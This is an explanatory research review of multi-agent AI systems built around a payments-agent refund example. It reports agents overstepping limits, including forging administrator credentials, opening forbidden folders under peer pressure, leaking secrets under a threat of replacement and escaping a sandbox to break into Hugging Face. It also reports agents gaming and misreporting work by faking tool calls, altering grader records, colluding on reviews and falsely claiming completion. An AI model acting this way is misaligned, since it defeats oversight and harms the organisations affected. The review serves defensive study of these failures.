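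A better summarizer helped only a little. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, 98% of notes kept the status wording, up from 59%. Approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 points, to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with so few items that drop could be chance. The new summaries often stated the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, without specifying what lacked verification, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

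Hu also put an UNVERIFIED tag back at the end of each of the 15 stripped notes. Approval fell by 15 to 27 points but stayed between 41% and 69%. The tag worked better right next to the claim, but this comparison is weak because only four notes per monitor still had a claim to attach it to.

### Why a warning to the monitor isn't enough

Stricter instructions helped some monitors but not others. Hu told six open-weight monitors that an action counts as authorized only if someone has verified the authorization, and that they must otherwise refuse or escalate. The status-loss effect disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama became so cautious that it approved far fewer safe actions, even when the note was marked VERIFIED.

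These results are uneven because the model also has to interpret the instruction. To follow it, a monitor must notice that a bare "this action is authorized" includes no sign of verification, since a lossy summary has removed the warning. It must also recognize verified claims, and not refuse everything that mentions authorization. Small models apparently differ in which of these they can do.

The original warning had a similar side effect. In the controlled test, it reduced Llama's approval of safe actions from 70% to 40%. In the chain experiment, the three monitors given the marked note approved an average of 3% of risky actions and 32% of safe ones, a gap of 29 points. After the note had passed through the chain, they approved 68% and 100%, a gap of 32 points. The warning made the monitors more reluctant to approve anything, but hardly better at distinguishing risky actions from safe ones.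 A company that relied on it would block a lot of routine work, and its staff would soon look for ways around the monitor.

Several limits affect how far these numbers apply to a real payments agent. The open-weight models in the controlled test have at most 14 billion parameters, and most are old by the standards of 2026. The monitors could only approve or refuse, although the right response to many of the risky actions is to ask someone. They had no tools, so they could not open an approval log. The "verified" condition is only another word in the note, so a monitor that approves whenever it sees VERIFIED will also approve when an attacker types it. The study is a preprint by a single author, who wrote the 40 risky actions himself.

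### Newer models lose sources and rules too

Studies of more recent models find related losses. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history, the user states something directly, for example that they live in Seattle. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as a third-party report. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the histories into memory notes under seven sets of instructions.

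In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes presented a claim as having more authority than its source allowed. In the remaining one, GPT-5.5 saved none of the unauthorized claims. On average, the models omitted 74% of these claims, saved 8% with their limits intact, and saved 18% without them. When a model saved such a claim, it therefore dropped the limits about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 dropped the limits from 5% of all these claims but from 46% of those it saved, so it looks much safer by the first measure.

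The researchers then gave memory notes without sources to seven models acting as agents. The models took the requested action in 50.3% of the cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of those where it was allowed. They evidently couldn't tell the cases apart because the notes were identical.

Compaction can also delete the rule that requires an approval. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces a benchmark of constraints that users add to a task, including steps the agent must verify first. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the compaction methods in that benchmark kept an average of 17% of the constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them to the context preserved most of them.

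*Governance Decay* (2026) measured what agents do after such a loss. No model violated the policy while it was in the full context, but after one compaction step the violation rate was 30% overall and 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash. In a related analysis, which included deliberate attacks, agents violated the policy in none of the 90 cases where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 cases where it did not.

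The type of rule also mattered. Violations of company-specific policies rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms that models learn in training rose by 6. "Refunds above $1,000 need the finance manager's approval" is a company-specific policy, and a model's training would not supply it if a summary left it out.

This also happens outside constructed tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can often recover lost details of the work from files on disk, but a prohibition the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

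### Labels that stay with the claim

Hu recommends storing verification status as structured data attached to each claim, but didn't build such a system. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar approach. Naming the source in ordinary prose in the notes reduced the rate of forbidden actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%. Correctly labeling what the claim could authorize reduced it to 5.8%, while success on permitted actions rose slightly, to 53.9%. Much like Hu's warning, a general warning that memory might be unreliable reduced both forbidden and permitted actions, in this case to 26% each.

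In a complete pipeline, software can't assume the label is correct. Zhan and colleagues had one model identify the message that supported each memory note and derived the label from that message's role. Adding labels reduced forbidden actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140. Only 70 of the 350 cases were set aside as a separate test, and zero forbidden actions in 70 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Labels also can't restore missing information, and the pipeline had saved the relevant claim in only 256 of the 350 permitted cases.

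The labels also depend on the harness. In this test, anything with the role *user* counted as authorized. That role can also cover messages from other agents, so a supervisor agent's claim that "the finance manager approved the refund" could get the strongest label. A real deployment would need a separate class for supervisors, and its designers would have to decide what a supervisor may authorize.

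Longer chains give broadly similar results. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through a chain of five agents. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claims, so the agents had nothing to verify them against, but each had to write a "concise verified summary". When the chain used five different models, only 31% of the claims kept their meaning to the end, and 59% of the content of the final summaries was unsupported material the agents had added. When one model filled all five places, 63% of the claims kept their meaning and 31% of the final content was unsupported additions.

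Cao and Dou then attached a record to each claim with its support status, source, evidence and history. In the chains built from a single model, at least 97% of the claims kept their meaning at every stage, and unsupported additions stayed at about 2%. The agents reproduced the whole record correctly in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on the stage. If the failures at each stage were independent, only about 60% of claims would have a correct record at all five. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters). The record kept the claims stable but did not make them better supported. That would still be useful for an approval, because a claim still marked unverified gives the payments agent a reason to check it.

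Hu tried writing the status as a field in JSON, a common format for structured data, inside text that a model then summarized. Llama kept the status attached to the claim in all 40 cases when it was in prose, but in only 10% when it was a JSON field. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 20–25% for prose and 85–88% for JSON. A structured field is therefore not reliably safer than a sentence if a language model has to copy it. The harness should copy the status instead, and keep it outside the text that models rewrite.

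A summary that combines several sources is hard to label. Giving it the lowest status among them seems safest, but Shah and Kathrotia point out that one untrusted message would then make the entire summary untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tried a version of this rule, and it reduced both forbidden and permitted actions to 5.1%. Labelling each claim separately avoids the problem but requires more bookkeeping.

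### Memory that links back to its sources

A memory system can also store the source and let the agent return to it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe MEMIR, a system that stores three types of content separately: verbatim passages from the conversation, cues such as names and dates, and factual claims. Every claim must link to at least one passage that supports it. A search can match any type, but a passage or a cue reaches the answering model only through a claim linked to it.

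MEMIR averaged 48.3 on a test of 400 questions about 100,000-token conversations, compared with 40.7 for the best rival. The gain was larger on contradictions between earlier and later statements (32.3 against 20.6). On questions where the right response was that the evidence is missing, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the best rival 25.0, but even 37.5 is low for an agent that should stop when it doesn't know. On a second test with shorter conversations, MEMIR led on most measures, but the model that graded the answers scored it below several rivals on questions that required combining facts.

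These are tests of question answering, and neither involves permission. MEMIR requires a supporting passage, but the passage doesn't have to be true. If the supervisor wrote "the finance manager approved the refund", that sentence would count as the source for the claim that the manager approved it.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on information that summaries leave out. A summarizer must choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question. If it condenses "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", an agent that later has to decide whether a snack is safe can't recover the allergy from the summary. On one set of 1,540 questions, existing summary-based memory systems failed on 15% to 23% because the summaries lacked evidence that was in the original logs. On a second set, one system failed on 30% for the same reason.

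TierMem keeps the full log in pages that nobody can change and links each summary to the pages it came from. A small model, the *router*, decides whether the summaries are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages. On the first set of questions, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% when it always searched the logs and 75.5% when it used only summaries. It used 54% fewer input tokens than searching the logs every time, or 46% fewer including the router's tokens. When the system went back to the logs, the links improved accuracy to 81.7%, from 77.5% with an ordinary search.

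The router is the weak point for payments. It identified only 72% of the cases in which the summary was insufficient and the log would have helped, and it answered the rest from the summary. That may be acceptable for questions about a conversation, where most errors do little harm. Before a $2,400 refund, the harness should always open the linked record rather than let a model decide whether to. If the record is the supervisor's message, the agent has found where the claim came from but still needs the approval log or a signed approval.

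## Do agents accept permission from supervisors, peers and strangers?

Suppose the harness has kept the source label, and the payments agent reads "the supervisor reports that the finance manager approved the refund on order 4417". The label helps only if the agent treats different sources differently. The agent has to decide whether a supervisor's report is enough to release $2,400, and it may have to make the same decision about a report from a peer or a stranger.

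### The confused deputy

An agent that accepts the wrong person's word can become a confused deputy. In Hardy's original case, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, the deputy was a compiler with permission to write usage statistics to a file in a protected directory. Users could also name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

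The file existed and the request had the normal form, so no deception was needed. The compiler had no way to check that its permission to write in that directory was meant for recording statistics, not for writing to any file a user named.

*Proof-of-Continuity* defines the confused deputy problem by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. This definition is too broad for the refund case. A customer can't draw on the company's account but the payments agent can, so when the customer asks for a refund and the agent pays, all four conditions hold even if the refund is proper. To exclude proper refunds, the definition needs a fifth condition, that nobody entitled to permit the action has permitted it.

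*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a multi-agent case. A user asks a supervisor agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email contains text requesting a payment. The supervisor passes this request to a finance subagent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The subagent has a valid credential, so the payment service authenticates it and makes the payment. The service can't detect that the request came from an untrusted email.

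The agent version differs from Hardy's in several ways. A compiler follows fixed code, while a model's decision depends on the wording of its prompt and can vary from run to run. With an agent, authority passes through several people and programs, and the request arrives inside a document or tool result rather than as an explicit command. The first difference could be an advantage because, unlike a compiler, a language model can check whether the requester is allowed to do what they request.

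However, models may rarely question whether a sender has the authority to give permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, points out that developers generally don't train models to question the user's authority. A harness can put other agents' messages in the *user* role, so models may defer to those agents too. This claim about training doesn't establish how often agents defer or to whom. Ma and colleagues' leak tests can't establish that either, because all 90 runs presented the requesting assistant as a trusted peer.

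### Rank and persuasion

The simplest experiments add one sentence to an exam question. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each in nine versions. One version was the plain question. The other eight added, without giving a reason, that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was a particular letter. That letter was correct in four versions and wrong in four.

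The table shows the clearest case, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical licensing questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% correctly.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
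| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's wrong answer also made the model more confident in its choice. A first-year student's correct answer lowered the model's accuracy, apparently because the model treated a student's support for an answer as a reason to avoid it.

A model that gets 54% of medical questions right should usually defer to a physician who gets 90% right. But here the prompt merely stated the rank, and the model gave it great weight without any evidence that a physician had been involved. Approvals have a further problem, because expertise doesn't give someone the authority to approve. The company's best accountant may know more about refunds than the finance manager and still have no right to approve one.

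Qwen-2.5-14B doesn't fit the pattern on the algebra questions. It scored 29.5% with no endorsement and 40.9% when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. A wrong hint shouldn't help, so the test without an endorsement probably measured this model badly. The researchers measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the models work through the problem, which is a poor way to test algebra.

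Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, examined the internals of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They selected medical questions that each model answered correctly without a hint. When given a wrong hint attributed to a physician, Llama answered 15% of these questions correctly, Qwen 29% and Gemma 34%. The paper compares these figures with a baseline of roughly 60%, but that must be the accuracy on all the questions. The baseline on the selected questions was 100%, so the drop is larger than the comparison suggests.

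Joswin and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. That seems too strong, because they trained the probes only on activity without hints, and such probes can miss knowledge that the model represents differently when given a hint.

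One of their examples also suggests that Gemma retained the relevant knowledge. When asked to reason step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma worked out the correct laboratory values, then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted them. A payments agent could similarly write, correctly, that it has seen no approval for a refund, and then issue the refund anyway.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that all five models it tested deferred more to several authorities than to one. With identical wording, they also deferred more when the claim came at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning, by up to 9.9 percentage points. The payments agent might therefore be more likely to defer to a handoff that ends with endorsements from three agents than to one with a single endorsement at the top, even if all three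 agents are repeating the same supervisor.

By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's claimed expertise did not affect how often models agreed with the user's wrong opinion. Models agreed more when the opinion began with "I believe" than with "they believe". Joswin and colleagues note that the earlier study put the opinion before the question, while theirs put it after. Placement may explain part of the conflict between the results, but it's hard to see why it would remove the effect of rank altogether. It is safer to conclude that unsupported opinions sway small models, and that the effect of rank depends on the setup.

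All of these studies test whether a model abandons a fact it learned in training. A model can't tell from its training whether the finance manager approved order 4417, so it has less reason to resist a false claim about permission than a false claim about medicine.

### A supervisor who wants a shortcut

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that could act in simulated workplaces with files, funds and approval records. They kept each of the 210 tasks the same while varying the supervisor, the other agents and the worker agent's memory in 16 combinations. Models judged the runs, and the researchers validated those judgments against human labels. A run counted as unsafe if the agent disclosed something without authorization, carried out a destructive operation or delivered deficient work.

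The supervisor in these tests was the human user, simulated with preset messages. A supportive supervisor stressed approvals and reversible steps. An adverse one pushed for immediate progress and asked the agent to act before verification or approval, release restricted material or carry out risky operations. The rate of unsafe runs was 42.7 percentage points higher with the adverse supervisor. The published figures imply rates of about 15% with the supportive supervisor and 57% with the adverse one, compared with 26.7% when everything was neutral. Most of the gap therefore comes from the adverse supervisor's pressure, and a smaller part from the supportive supervisor making agents more careful.

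All six models' rates rose from the neutral setting to the adverse supervisor, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.2 went from 30% to 75%, while Tencent's HY-3 went from 13% to 21%.

It is sometimes hard to judge whether this obedience is a mistake. A user has authority over an agent and can waive some precautions, such as a second proofreading, but not a rule that exists to control users, such as one requiring the finance manager's sign-off. The agent has to know which kind of rule it's dealing with, and it can't learn that from an urgent message from the boss.

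Adding peer agents that warned against unsafe requests reduced the unsafe rate under an adverse supervisor by only 5.8 points, and only three of the six models improved. More adverse influences didn't always lead to more unauthorized disclosure. The disclosure rate rose from 16.5% with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third influence may add redundancy or conflict, but they didn't test this explanation.

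A supervising agent can also invent the authority it invokes. The Greek broadcaster Skai reports in *«Εκμεταλλευτείτε κάθε αδυναμία»* that the security company Irregular built a simulated firm in which a lead agent managed two subagents. The lead agent had instructions to be a strict manager and to encourage creative ways around obstacles. When a user wanted information from a document that only administrators could open, a subagent correctly replied that it had no access. The lead agent falsely claimed that the board was furious and wanted results by any means. The subagent then forged administrator credentials, opened the document and handed over the information.

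This is a single episode, so it doesn't give a failure rate, and the lead agent's instructions made trouble more likely. Still, the subagent could not tell a real board order from an invented one, because both would have reached it as a sentence from its supervisor.

### What ten teammates said and did

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment on peer influence at Check Point, a security company. An agent on a finance team had instructions not to open a certain folder. The report it had to write required a file in that folder, so the right course was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers scripted these updates, which let them change one thing at a time over hundreds of runs.

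| Series | What the teammates posted | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First | No attempt at influence | 33% |
| First | The restriction is gone, and several of us have read the file | 11% |
| First | Delay costs more than a brief look | 9% |
| First | A request to return a favor | 17% |
| First | One teammate agrees to comply, then opens the file | 48% |
| Main | No teammate changes course | 44% |
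| Main | Four teammates change course | 74% |
| Main | Eight teammates change course | 98% |

The two series have different baselines, so the 11% belongs with the 33% and the 98% with the 44%.

Telling agents that the restriction was gone cut violations to a third of the baseline. If agents believed whatever they were told, this should have been the most effective message, because it would have removed the reason not to open the folder. Teammates who changed course had the largest effect, though they asked for nothing and gave no reason.

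The effective messages came from teammates who had first agreed to follow the rule and then reported, without pressuring the agent, that they had reconsidered. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, whereas an agent can more easily recognize open advocacy as pressure. The difference between words and deeds doesn't fully explain the results. Every deed reached the agent as a message on the board, and violations still fell when the agent was told both that the restriction was gone and that several teammates had read the file.

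A detail in the results supports this reading. In about 90% of the violations that followed a reversal, the agent gave no explanation. In the rest, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The reversals may have made that message believable, since several colleagues were apparently acting on it. Laurmaa doesn't explain who posted the message, so this is a guess.

If this reading is right, training agents to resist pushy messages would miss the more dangerous ones. A supervisor's "refund approved" contains no argument or plea and looks like routine information. Most of Hu's monitors readily approved risky actions once a claim of authorization no longer came with a warning. Agreement among eight colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been copying one another, and none of them had the right to lift the restriction.

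The numbers call for caution because Check Point sells controls of the kind the article recommends, Laurmaa doesn't name the model, and the experiment used only one scenario. The researchers also adjusted that scenario so the agent would break the rule about half the time, which leaves the most room for messages to raise or lower that rate. An agent that almost never opened the folder might hardly respond to the same reversals.

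*Workerville* also shows that open encouragement can lead agents to act unsafely. Its adverse peers praised shortcuts and urged the agent to bypass approvals, and the unsafe rate was 39.8 points higher with them than with protective peers. Part of that gap must come from the protective peers' warnings, so the two experiments contradict each other less sharply than they first appear to. Still, the drop from 33% to 11% shouldn't be generalized into a rule that agents resist persuasion.

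The agent's account did not help identify the cause. In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, it never mentioned a teammate. A company that asks its payments agent why it issued a wrong refund could get an explanation that leaves out what influenced the decision. The messages the agent had read, in their original order, would be better evidence.

### Peers with a shared reward

Agents can also approve one another's work to earn a reward. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents completed ten tasks and judged each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The researchers made this impossible by limiting each agent to sending 1,000 characters per turn, when logs averaged 5,289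 characters. Both agents earned a bonus for each verdict that matched the truth.

The agents had solved 85–94% of the tasks correctly, so accepting without the log usually gave the right verdict, even though it always broke the rule. Across ten models, pairs colluded in 94% of the sequences, and both agents broke the rule in 66% of all rounds.

The pairs came to break the rule in different ways. Pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly negotiated the violation openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically broke the rule and earned the bonus, and then the other followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often ignored the rule without discussing it. Those Claude agents can't have been accepting permission from a peer, because neither had offered any and both were responding to the same reward.

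The payments agent could therefore receive a note that a reviewer accepted the returns agent's work, and the note could be right about the work but wrong about the review. Relying on the note would usually lead to the right payment, but it would fail in the cases the review was introduced to catch.

Peers can spread objections as well as violations. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, with explicit instructions not to cheat. One agent discovered how to get trivial proofs past the automatic checker. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents could study the trick, and some agents passed it on in direct messages. Others examined the suspicious proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints and proposed fixes. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so what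 an agent had seen and worked on evidently influenced which side it took.

### Strangers who offer help

A stranger has no authority to give an agent permission, but may have something the agent can use. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that AE Studio, an AI company, gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a secret token to protect. The coding agents could visit a forum where 24 unfamiliar agents had the solution. To get it, the coding agents had to hand over the token and run a setup script.

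In 181 trials, agents gave up the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. Telling agents that another agent would replace them if they failed raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material.

Nobody in this experiment claimed authority over the token. The agents' instructions described it as secret, and the strangers only offered a trade. Better checks on who may approve a disclosure would have made no difference to an agent that didn't look for approval.

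Of 43 agents that surrendered the token, 8 told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. (The count must cover more than the 181 trials, since 15% of 181 is only 27.) This is consistent with Check Point's finding, because an agent can accurately report what it did without usefully explaining why.

Strangers can also pretend to be someone with authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access on a live chat server. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with them freely, and some impersonated the agents' owners. The study recorded ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behavior. It was exploratory and had no controlled comparisons, so these counts don't measure how often an agent would mistake an impostor for its owner.

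### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests would measure their full ability. Agents found a way out and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test tasks. The agents had been exchanging notes through a shared software service not meant for messages.

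If these agents took anything as permission, it was most likely their peers' conduct. Laurmaa quotes a message in which an agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists messages between agents as one of three joint causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long periods.

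Peer influence explains how the behavior spread better than how it began. In May, before any message board existed, an agent that couldn't download the files for a spreadsheet task tried to break through the shared service. Impossible tasks also had a strong effect of their own. Of the 898 test tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training contributed too. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned reward for copying hidden answers or exploring systems outside the task, and both behaviors became more common during training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

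Some of the evidence suggests that agents knew they didn't have permission. The agent in Laurmaa's quotation recognized that the action was out of scope. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. An agent that believed it was allowed to take the answers would have had less reason to hide where it got them.

The confused deputy in the intrusion was an ordinary server at Hugging Face, not a language model. An agent submitted a dataset, and the server processed it with its own privileges and returned confidential information that the agent had no right to see. The case resembles Hardy's compiler.

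In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it changed the harness and instructions together. Still, the result suggests that the same models behave very differently when the text around a task specifies the task's limits.

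### When the permission came from the user or the tester

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. In such a case, what the testers told the models about their environment matters most. Suppose a tester says that a network is a simulation and that the model may attack anything in it, but a configuration mistake then connects the model to the internet. The permission is genuine and the tester is entitled to give it, but it can't cover a stranger's server, because the owner hasn't agreed to the attack.

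This doesn't fit the confused deputy pattern well, because the model would have judged the tester's authority correctly, so verifying the tester's identity wouldn't have helped. The model would have had to notice that its surroundings didn't match the description, for example because a system belonged to a real company, and then stop and ask.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002. The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and falsely told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked routine on their own. *When AI becomes the attacker*, an article in the security publication teiss, reports that automated systems carried out the vast majority of the tactical work against about 30 organizations.

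The claim to work for a security firm would not have been enough even if it had been true. Such firms are allowed to attack a client's systems because the client has agreed to it. An employee's job title can make it more likely that such an agreement exists, but the consent has to come from the client. The agent would have needed a record of that consent naming the systems it covered.

GTG-1002 also differs from Hardy's case in what the attackers gained. Hardy's user took advantage of the compiler's permission to write to the billing file. Claude had no permissions in the targets' networks, and the attackers gained its labor instead. Restricting an agent's privileges therefore protects a company against its own payments agent, but does much less to protect an organization from an attack by someone else's agent.

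## What goes wrong when "done" is taken as proof?

Suppose the payments agent has seen the finance manager's actual approval for the refund on order 4417. It can still make a mistake if another agent wrongly reports that the goods are back, or that someone has already paid the refund. Both are claims that an action occurred, and the approval can't make them true.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such claims, compares whether the record of a run shows that the agent completed its task with whether the agent's final report claims it did. It calls a run *completion-unfaithful* if the report claims completion but the record doesn't support it. An agent that fails and says so counts as faithful. An unsupported claim of completion can make the next agent skip a step, while a completed task that the report doesn't claim can make it repeat one.

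### Five ways to get a false "done"

- An agent reports an intention as a result. It writes "I'll issue the refund now", its run ends before the tool call, and the supervisor summarizes this as "refund issued".
- A system accepts a request but never completes it. A payment provider may answer "received" within a second and reject the payment an hour later.
- An agent completes only part of the work. Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent builds software. In the current documentation, Replit explains that rolling an app back to an earlier state leaves the database unchanged by default. An agent could truthfully report a rollback while deleted records were still missing.
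- An agent invents the output, or gets it from a simulation. For example, it may run the refund in a test environment where no money moves.
- Something undoes a true result. The refund leaves the company's account on Monday and comes back on Wednesday because the customer's bank account is closed.

A reviewer could catch the first problem by checking a log of the agent's tool calls, which contains no refund call. The last problem wouldn't appear there because it happened after the agent had finished. Agents can also tamper with logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion conducted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

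### How often "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which models work as customer-service agents for simulated companies. Software compares the final state of each run with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message claimed success. In another 753 the agent admitted failure or handed the case over, and the rest were ambiguous.

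A downstream agent instead needs to know how often a claim of success is false. The last column of the table gives an estimate based on Advani's counts, assuming that every successful run ended with such a claim.

| Simulated company | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retailer | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
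| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but these tasks also differ from the rest in other ways.

The rate of false success reports varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, two Claude models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its reasoning, the Qwen model often argued that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

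Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases such as "has been processed", and people agreed with the classification in 91.5% of 200 checked cases. But an agent that issued a refund correctly and missed another part of the customer's request could also count as a false success, so some of these claims of success were probably partly true.

Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, a test of tasks in personal apps, where agents marked 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs as successes in a status field. The models were older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani had to exclude two other agent designs because they always recorded success when they finished, so a supervisor could not use that field to tell whether the task had succeeded.

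Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on long reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. The agents had to review every file and report how they had scoped the review. All the files fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Eleven models did 100 runs each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 40 because it refused three of the five tasks.

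| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of full coverage | Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% |
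| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |

Overall, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. About 55% of all reviews were therefore both incomplete and misleading.

The false claims also hid real problems. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers know that someone still has to check the remaining files.

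In a separate experiment, six of the models were required to split the work among subagents. This increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but didn't test this. OpenAI attributed earlier false claims by its o3 model to such rewards and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

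These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary refunds. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI found much lower rates of misbehavior when it simulated deployment on coding tasks from its own employees. The most common category appeared in about 0.25% of tasks. That figure covers only the misbehavior OpenAI detected in ordinary coding work, so it doesn't contradict the review experiment.

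Developers also use system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests, to report on models' false claims. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the model as less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorization. A model that makes fewer false claims therefore isn't necessarily more careful about the claims it accepts. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's card for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

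### When other agents build on the claim

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) followed false information through a chain of three agents. An attacker misled a worker, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' results. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. The researchers tested five aggregators from three developers on 150 to 180 items each. In the 757 cases where the worker was wrong, the aggregators repeated the error 751 times.

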